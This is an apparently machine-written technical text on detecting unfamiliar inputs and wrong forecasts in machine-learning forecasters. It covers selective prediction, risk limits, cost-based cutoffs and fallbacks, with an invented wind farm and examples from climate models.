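A forecaster that uses a dozen current readings has inputs more like a patient's record than a long signal. In 2020, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested many uncertainty methods on electronic health records, using clinically relevant groups of patients as the unfamiliar cases. Almost all the methods failed to identify these patients convincingly. Detection may therefore be hard even with a short list of inputs, although the health records mix numbers with categories and the methods are now several years old.

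Tests on images help to explain why detectors miss, although they are further from forecasting. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance on its internal features could flag dogs as outside the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network was not trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

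They also examined four networks trained on about a thousand types of object. For each, they trained a simple classifier on the network's features from both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which no real detector can do. Even this classifier could not separate the hardest unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, so the features lacked enough usable information to tell them apart. Where the information was present, irrelevant features often obscured it. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

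At the wind farm, a detector that uses only the forecaster's internal features may likewise miss the icy morning, because humidity matters little in records without ice. A separate detector that uses the original readings avoids this problem.

None of these studies measured misses in an operational forecasting service. Their results help rule out weak methods, such as using the classifier's confidence, but finding a detector's miss rate for a particular forecaster still requires testing it on that forecaster.

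### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong forecasts

An unfamiliar input can lead to a good forecast, and a familiar one to a bad forecast. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should therefore aim to reject wrong predictions. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside this set, however familiar it looks.

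One of their examples is a network that classifies 93.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. As the pictures become brighter, its accuracy drops to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which they become out-of-distribution. Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures receives 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 at the mildest brightening. It rejects all the brightened pictures, including 804 that the network would have classified correctly, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including 63 that the network gets wrong. It therefore misses 24% of the network's errors, although its miss rate for unfamiliar pictures is zero.

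Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on two kinds of network, with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They found that a monitor's success at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor best at this may not be the best at catching errors. Monitors also worked better when fitted without the training images that the network had misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's cutoff, also treats the network's errors as what a monitor should detect.

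*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. Forecasts are almost never exactly right, so a forecaster's scope needs a tolerance, such as an error of at most 15 MW. In weather forecasting, however, the same readings can come before a small error on one day and a large one on another. No monitor can therefore reject all the forecasts that exceed the tolerance and no others, so the practical target is to reject inputs with a high chance of a large error.

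Li and colleagues judge detectors by the opposite standard, whether they recognise inputs from a different distribution. They argue that larger models, more data and ensembles do not remove the mismatch between how uncertain a model is and how unfamiliar its input is. Flagging a gusty spring day when the forecast is uncertain is a mistake by their standard, but the flag can be a useful warning by Guérin and colleagues' standard. A detector that measures uncertainty fails by both standards on the icy morning, when the forecaster predicts 95 MW with high confidence.

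For deciding whether to use a forecast, it is better to detect errors, as Guérin and colleagues do, than unfamiliar inputs, because only errors harm operators. But engineers can count errors only in conditions for which they have outcomes. If they choose a monitor because it catches last year's errors, and last year had no ice, they don't know how well it works in ice. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also useful when the forecast happens to be right. A gauge stuck at 8 m/s still leads to a good forecast when the wind really is 8 m/s, but someone needs to repair it.

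*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the model's internal representation of the situation, which EASA's guidance on monitoring mentions alongside the model's inputs and outputs. The monitor discards a prediction if that representation lacks the features on which the model relies. The paper calls inputs that fail this check "out-of-model-scope", whereas Guérin and colleagues use that term for wrong predictions. The monitor could catch an input that looks normal but leaves those features inactive. It would probably accept the icy morning, because strong wind, the feature the forecaster relies on, is present.

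### Holding out whole regimes

Measuring how often a detector misses requires unfamiliar cases that the engineers did not use to build the forecaster, fit the detector or set its cutoff. The simplest source is a whole regime from the records, such as every storm or every hour below −5 °C. Holding out random hours doesn't work, because similar hours from the same storm stay in the training data. The engineers remove the regime, retrain the forecaster and detector, and count how many of the removed hours the detector accepts. They repeat this for other regimes and report each miss rate separately, because the average can be good even if the detector always misses one regime.

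At the invented farm, the engineers deleted the icy hours as outliers. If someone kept a copy, those hours are an ideal test set because the readings are real, the outcomes are known, and the forecaster has never trained on them.

### Injecting faults

Records may contain no example of a particular sensor fault, but engineers can create one. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, provide programs for four kinds:

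- a spike or brief shift in one channel, also displaced in time;
- a break in the usual relation between channels;
- a change of trend and seasonal pattern, with data missing around the change;
- a sensor failure that spreads to other channels.

Each fault has five levels of severity. The program places the fault where it should affect the forecast most, for example near a change in the series. It alters only the history, so the model still has to predict the true future. Each faulty history has a clean version for comparison.

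Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of energy, electricity use and weather. Faults of the first two kinds raised errors by at most 18%, while the other two kinds caused every increase of tenfold or more. TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, had the second-lowest error on clean data, but faults multiplied its error by 555 on average. An LSTM ranked 14th on clean data, but faults multiplied its error by only 1.07. The LSTM's error probably grew so little because its internal values cannot exceed fixed limits, which also prevents such networks from predicting record floods.

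The largest ratios overstate the danger of a real change in conditions because they come from cases that represent false readings. In the third kind of fault, the history switches to a new trend but the future continues the old one. A forecaster that sensibly follows the new trend makes a huge error, and even repeating the last reading gives an average ratio of 106.

TS-Fault measures forecast errors, not detection, but engineers can run a detector on the same pairs. They set the cutoff on separate clean histories, then record for each faulty history whether the detector flags it and whether the forecast error exceeds their tolerance. Suppose they test 200 faulty histories at the invented farm:

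| | Forecast within tolerance | Forecast outside tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 75 | 45 |
| Detector accepts | 65 | 15 |

The detector misses 80 of the 200 faults, or 40%. It misses 15 of the 60 bad forecasts, or 25%, and flags 75 forecasts that were good enough to use. Publishing these counts lets readers judge the detector on either faults or bad forecasts. The engineers should also report results for each level of severity, because a detector may catch a gauge that is wrong by 5 m/s and miss one that is wrong by 1 m/s.

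### How many cases a test needs

If a detector misses none of n independent cases, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

A detector that catches all 60 of 60 cases could still have a miss rate of up to 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. TS-Fault has 20 pairs for each combination of dataset, fault and severity, so a detector with no misses on those 20 could still have a miss rate of up to 14%. If a detector misses 6 of 60 cases, its measured miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%.

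These figures assume that the cases are independent, but hours from the same storm or icy spell are not. If the 60 icy hours come from three separate spells, the engineers may have only three independent cases. Even if the detector catches all three, it could still miss up to 63% of future spells. It is therefore safest to count events instead of hours. If the engineers want a miss rate per hour, they can estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole events instead of single hours, but that estimate is unreliable with only three events.

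## How much to withhold for a stronger guarantee, and what to use instead

Engineers can make any detector miss fewer bad forecasts by lowering its cutoff, but it will also withhold more good ones, and each of those needs a replacement. Researchers in selective prediction study how much accuracy improves when a model withholds forecasts in doubtful cases.

### Error against answer rate

A selective forecaster consists of a forecaster f and a selection rule g, which equals 1 when the system issues the forecast and 0 when it withholds it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define its answer rate φ and its selective risk R, the average loss among issued forecasts, as

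φ = E[g(x)] and R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / φ,

where ℓ is the loss for one case. Suppose the engineers at the invented wind farm count a forecast as bad if it is wrong by more than 15 MW, so that the loss is 1 for a bad forecast and 0 for any other. They rank 1,000 held-out hours by how closely several models agree, and test four answer rates that they chose beforehand.

| Answer rate | Bad forecasts issued | Measured risk | Upper limit on the true risk |
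|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 45 of 900 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 75% | 15 of 750 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A risk–coverage curve plots risk against answer rate. With a random ranking, the curve would be flat at 8%. A perfect ranking would put all 80 bad forecasts last, and the risk would reach zero at an answer rate of 92%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to set the highest acceptable risk and answer as often as possible, and the other is to set the lowest acceptable answer rate and minimise the risk.

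### A guaranteed limit on the error

The measured risk can be low by luck, so the last column gives a limit that allows for this. If e of n issued forecasts were bad, the limit b solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer bad forecasts if the true risk is b. With four answer rates and δ = 1.25% for each, all four limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. An engineer who wants to guarantee a risk of at most 5% must therefore withhold a quarter of the forecasts, even though the measured risk was already 5% when only a tenth were withheld.

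Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches for the best cutoff automatically by repeated halving, which takes about 13 steps for 5,000 cases, and divides the allowed chance of failure among the steps. They tested it on a network that misclassified 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs. With the error rate limited to 2% at 99.9% confidence, the network answered 85% of new pictures and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a limit of 1%, it answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. The proof assumes that every cutoff is fixed in advance, but the search picks each one after seeing the results for the last. Choosing a short list of cutoffs beforehand, as at the wind farm, avoids this problem.

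Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, extends conformal prediction from misses to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose a bad forecast has a loss of 1 if the farm issues it and 0 if it withholds it. With n held-out hours, the engineers choose the highest answer rate for which

(number of bad forecasts issued + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

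The chance that the farm issues a bad forecast in the next hour is then at most α, if that hour is exchangeable with the held-out ones. With α = 2%, the 75% answer rate meets the limit, because 16/1,001 is 1.6%, but the 90% answer rate does not.

This limits bad forecasts as a share of all hours, including those with no forecast. Among the 75% of hours with a forecast, the share of bad ones could be as high as 2%/0.75, or 2.7%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats limiting each share as a separate goal, since some users care about the total damage and others about how far they can trust each forecast. It also handles continuous losses such as squared error, which suit forecasters better than a count of bad forecasts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets one threshold for which cases to answer and another for how large a set of possible answers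 to give.

### What a change in conditions does to the guarantee

All these limits assume that future hours resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the farm uses the 75% answer rate and 50 of the next 1,000 hours are icy. The models agree closely on 95 MW in icy hours, so the farm issues all 50 forecasts, and all are bad. In the other 950 hours it issues about 712 forecasts, of which 14 are bad. The selective risk is 64/762, or 8.4%, well above the 3.5% limit. The farm would not detect the problem by monitoring the answer rate, which rises only slightly, to about 76%.

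A selection rule that reacts to unfamiliar inputs can do better, but may leave few usable predictions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 ways of attaching 95% intervals to predictions on seven engineering datasets. For one dataset, they trained models of a power plant's output on the coolest 75% of hours and tested them on the hottest 25%. Under the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval had average coverage between 40 and 75%.

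The remaining method, weighted conformal prediction, withholds an answer by returning an infinite interval. On the five datasets where the test cases lay beyond the training range, it withheld 98% of its answers. That is sensible, since the calibration data contain nothing about those conditions, but it leaves almost no forecasts to use. The few finite intervals it gave for the strength of old concrete contained the true value only 67% of the time.

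In the other two datasets, the inputs still looked ordinary but their relation to the outcome had changed, in one because an engine had developed a new fault and in the other because an air-quality sensor had entered its first winter. The method withheld 85% of answers on average across all seven datasets, so it must have answered about half the cases in these two.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead recomputes the limit on selective risk over a moving window of recent cases. This is feasible at the wind farm because each outcome arrives within about an hour. But a short window gives a loose limit. Even if none of 100 issued forecasts is bad, the risk can only be bounded below 3% at 95% confidence, and that bound does not account for ice that forms tomorrow.

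### A year of alarms

Suppose 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year (1%) at the invented farm are out-of-distribution. The table compares two cutoffs for the same detector.

| | Stricter cutoff for flagging | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar hours caught | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar hours caught | 70 | 84 |
| Unfamiliar hours missed | 18 | 4 |
| False alarms | 434 | 2,602 |
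| Answer rate | 94% | 69% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 14% | 3% |

Most alarms are false in both columns because ordinary hours outnumber unfamiliar ones by 99 to 1. With the looser cutoff, the farm withholds about 160 more ordinary forecasts for each additional unfamiliar hour it catches. The share of issued forecasts made in unfamiliar hours falls from 0.2% to 0.07%. Without a detector, it would be 1%.

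### How costs set the cutoff

Whether that is worth doing depends on two costs. Let M be the extra cost of using the learned forecast instead of the fallback in an unfamiliar hour, and F the extra cost of using the fallback in an ordinary hour. The yearly cost is

(missed hours) × M + (false alarms) × F.

If M is €3,000 and F is €50, the total is €264,000 without a detector, €75,700 with the stricter cutoff and €142,100 with the looser one. If M rises to €20,000, perhaps because the farm would otherwise leave the grid short of power, the looser cutoff is cheaper, at €210,100 compared with €381,700 for the stricter one.

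More generally, it pays to withhold a forecast if the probability p that the hour is unfamiliar satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

With costs of €50 and €3,000, this threshold is 1.6%. An alarm can be worth acting on even if it is false 98% of the time, so the low share of real alarms in the table is not reason enough alone to reject the detector. The engineers should flag an hour if its score is at least 99 × 50/3,000 = 1.65 times as common among unfamiliar hours as among ordinary ones. The factor of 99 comes from the rarity of unfamiliar hours, so if next winter has five times as many, the cutoff should change even if the detector and the costs stay the same.

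Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a limit on risk because it is often hard to assign a meaningful penalty, for example when an autopilot hands control back to a driver. Someone still has to justify setting that limit at 2% rather than 5%, though. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines a limit on risk with a value for each answer and a known penalty for each refusal. It assumes independent cases from one distribution, which an hourly forecaster does not have.

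M depends on the fallback as much as on the learned model, because it is the difference between their errors. If the fallback is just as wrong in icy hours, M is zero and switching to it saves nothing, even with a perfect detector.

### Returning to the original calculation

Weather and climate modellers were combining neural networks with a fallback long before the recent learned forecasters. *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes* (Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues, 2008) describes a network trained to imitate the part of a climate model that computes heating by sunlight. The network was about 20 times as fast as the original code and usually very accurate, but on rare inputs its errors were large.

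Their "compound parameterization" adds another network that uses the same inputs to predict the size of the imitating network's error. If the predicted error is more than two standard deviations above the average, the climate model runs the original code at that place and time. Predicted and actual errors correlated at 0.87 on independent data. The largest error in the heating rate fell from 46.1 to 9.5 °C per day, while the typical error barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.17.

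Only about 1% of cases go back to the original code, so the system is about 9 times as fast as that code if the error network takes as long to run as the imitating one. If false alarms raised that share to 20%, the system would be only about 3 times as fast, which is why Krasnopolsky and colleagues decided against simple statistical range checks. They also save the rejected cases, with the original code's answers, to retrain the network on later.

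The original code is an unusually good fallback because the network's only task is to reproduce it, so by definition the code makes no error on the cases it takes over. A wind farm has no equivalent fallback, since the learned forecast must match real output and every alternative has errors of its own.

### A climate model that switches off its corrections

Sanford and colleagues used their detectors in this harder setting. Their climate model divides the atmosphere into 13,824 columns about 200 km wide, which is too coarse to represent individual storms. At every 15-minute step, a network adds a correction to each column. The network is trained to pull the model towards a simulation with a 3 km grid. When a detector flags a column as unfamiliar, the model omits the correction there and uses only its physics. The table shows errors in the yearly averages, relative to the fine simulation.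 The temperature is for the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up.

| Run | Columns without correction | Temperature (K) | Rain (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Corrected temperature and humidity | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| Corrected wind as well | 0% | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| The same, with the box detector | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
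| The same, with a one-class detector on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| The same, with a one-class detector on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

The crash came from a feedback loop. Each correction changes the state of the air, which is the network's input at the next step. If the network warms a column slightly too much, the next input is further from the training data, where the correction is less reliable and may add more heat. In the run that crashed, the upper air over the tropics was too warm from early on, and its temperature rose sharply just before day 38.

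The box detector broke this loop too late. It flagged tropical columns only once they were hotter than anything in the training data, when the error was already large. Nearly every column near the equator then stayed hot and flagged. A run that avoids a crash can therefore still be much worse than one with no machine learning. The best one-class detectors caught the drift while it was small, so the columns soon resembled the training data again and the corrections could resume.

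The team later found that its software had applied the wind corrections upside down, giving the highest level the correction meant for the lowest. With this fixed, the wind corrections no longer crash the model. The 38-day crash therefore shows more about a programming error, and how a detector can contain one, than about learned corrections in general. The detector may also have made the error harder to notice, since the run that used it scored well.

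The team then repeated the runs with four differently initialised networks, and faded the corrections out near the top of the atmosphere. The detector made almost no difference to the temperature error at 850 hPa, which averaged 1.31 K without it and 1.30 K with it. But at 200 hPa, around 12 km up, it cut the temperature error from 3.30 to 1.24 K, and it cut the error in water vapour from 3.40 to 2.38 kg/m². Physics alone had errors of 2.48 K and 2.79 kg/m², so on both measures the learned corrections improved on physics alone only when the detector was used. The detector switched off the correction in about 21% of columns. It helped most with the worst of the four networks, whose errors fell by up to 60%, so its main value was in limiting the harm from an unlucky training run.

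The corrected runs also show that no single cutoff is best for both temperature and water vapour. Turning the correction off in about 20% of columns gave the most accurate temperatures, while turning it off in about 60% gave the most accurate water vapour.

### Blending instead of switching

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, combine the two approaches. Their network computes the effect of storm clouds in the climate model ICON and also predicts its own error, so it needs no separate detector. They convert the predicted error to a percentile q of the errors predicted on validation data, and give the network a weight λ that is 1 for q up to p₀, 0 from p₁ upwards, and

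λ = (p₁ − q) / (p₁ − p₀)

in between. The result is λ times the network's output plus 1 − λ times that of the conventional scheme. With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, a case at the 35th percentile gets half of each.

In a one-year simulation, the blend had an error of 0.387 mm a day in average rainfall by latitude, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network alone. The comparison is biased toward the blend, because Heuer and colleagues chose these values of p₀ and p₁ for their low error on this measure. The network used alone had also been trained without the penalties for violating conservation laws.

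On data like the validation set, the average weight would be 0.35, but inside ICON it was 0.67. Heuer and colleagues interpret the difference as a considerable shift in the inputs. The higher weight means that the network predicted smaller errors in the unfamiliar model than in the one it was trained on. ICON's columns may really be easier, but the network could also be overconfident when judging its own errors, and the weight can't be used to tell which. Heuer and colleagues accept that a separate detector like Sanford's might be more reliable on out-of-distribution inputs.

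Stability no longer depends on the fallback either. When Heuer and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs, both the blend and the network alone ran stably for 20 years. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports stable runs with several kinds of network in a low-resolution climate model. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a decade-long ICON simulation with a learned cloud scheme. They attribute its stability to physical constraints and repeated tests inside the running model. They also confirm Krasnopolsky and colleagues' finding that accuracy on stored data is not enough. Their scheme does not yet reduce ICON's average errors. The reason to use a fallback in these models is now more to improve accuracy than to prevent crashes.

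### Choosing a fallback for the wind farm

A physics-based model is the natural first choice because its equations still apply in weather nobody has recorded. It only helps if it includes the process that has changed. For example, a calculation of power from measured wind doesn't account for ice.

Climatology, the average output for that hour and time of year, uses no current readings, so no sensor fault can affect it. Its errors are large but rarely enormous. The operator can also forecast one hour ahead by repeating the last measured output, which is zero once ice has stopped the turbines, but this method is of little use for forecasting a day ahead.

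The engineers need to compare these options on the flagged hours, since those are the only hours in which the fallback will run. Suppose they do so for the 504 hours that the stricter cutoff flags, and find these average errors in MW:

| Forecast | 434 ordinary hours | 70 unfamiliar hours | All 504 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned forecaster | 6 | 60 | 13.5 |
| Power calculated from measured wind | 8 | 60 | 15.2 |
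| Climatology | 28 | 33 | 28.7 |
| Last measured output | 9 | 5 | 8.4 |

The calculation from measured wind is the best substitute for the learned forecast in ordinary hours, but it is useless in unfamiliar ones. Climatology nearly halves the error in unfamiliar hours but doubles it over all flagged hours, because most alarms are false. It is still the right choice if a 60 MW error costs far more than twice as much as a 30 MW one. A test over the whole year would not have shown these differences, because 70 hours hardly affect an average over 8,760 hours.

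Another option is to keep the forecast and widen its interval. An interval of 0 to 100 MW is always correct, but a grid operator using it has to hold enough reserve for the whole farm. Lawal and colleagues found the same problem in Gaussian processes, a method whose intervals widen away from the training data. Some intervals reached full coverage under severe shift only because they were twice as wide as the entire range of the quantity being predicted. If the farm has records of enough unfamiliar hours, calibrating on those alone can give a narrower interval.

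A human forecaster can use information that no model receives, such as a camera image of the blades. With the stricter cutoff, the forecaster would check one or two cases a day, of which one in seven is real. With the looser cutoff, it would be about seven a day, of which one in 32 is real, and people who check that many false alarms may stop looking closely. The farm also needs an automatic fallback for alarms at night.

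### What switching between models can break

Switching adds jumps that neither model would produce alone. Sanford and colleagues saw sharp edges on the map between columns with and without the correction, because the correction is often largest just before a column counts as unfamiliar. Fading the correction out gradually made the edges smoother but changed accuracy little, with temperature errors of 1.45 to 1.61 K, compared with 1.58 K for the sharp switch.

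If the score at the wind farm hovers around the cutoff, the forecast could alternate between 80 MW and a climatological 35 MW, and a grid operator might start and stop another power plant in response. Using two cutoffs prevents most of this switching. For example, the forecast could switch to the climatological value when the score exceeds 10 and switch back only when the score drops below 7.

Switching can also break a balance. If one model forecasts the total for a region and another forecasts one of its farms, the farm forecasts may no longer add up to the total. Blending avoids this for linear balances if every output has the same weight. When one model satisfies the balance exactly and the other misses it by r, the blend misses it by λr, where λ is the second model's weight. This no longer holds if the weights differ between outputs, so the engineers would have to project the result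 back onto the balance.

In a rollout, once the fallback starts, it may run indefinitely without the learned model taking over again. The learned model's input then comes from the fallback, and the detector can flag that input as unfamiliar even when nothing is wrong. In the corrected climate runs, the detector flagged only 2.6% of held-out columns from the fine simulation, but about 25% of those from the coarse model running on physics alone.

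Prediction intervals calibrated on the learned forecaster's errors do not apply to the fallback, which needs its own calibration. They may also be unsuitable for the learned forecasts that remain. For example, if 900 of 1,000 intervals contain the outcome and the detector withholds 200 forecasts, 190 of them with correct intervals, coverage drops from 90% to 89% (710 of the remaining 800). Calibrating only on accepted hours corrects this.

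The share of cases that go to the fallback can change over longer periods. Heuer and colleagues expect the network's weight to fall as the climate moves away from the training data, which protects the simulation from extrapolation. But the network and the conventional scheme have different biases, so part of the change in simulated rainfall could come from the shift between schemes rather than from the warming. Anyone estimating a trend from such a simulation needs the record of weights as well as the rainfall.
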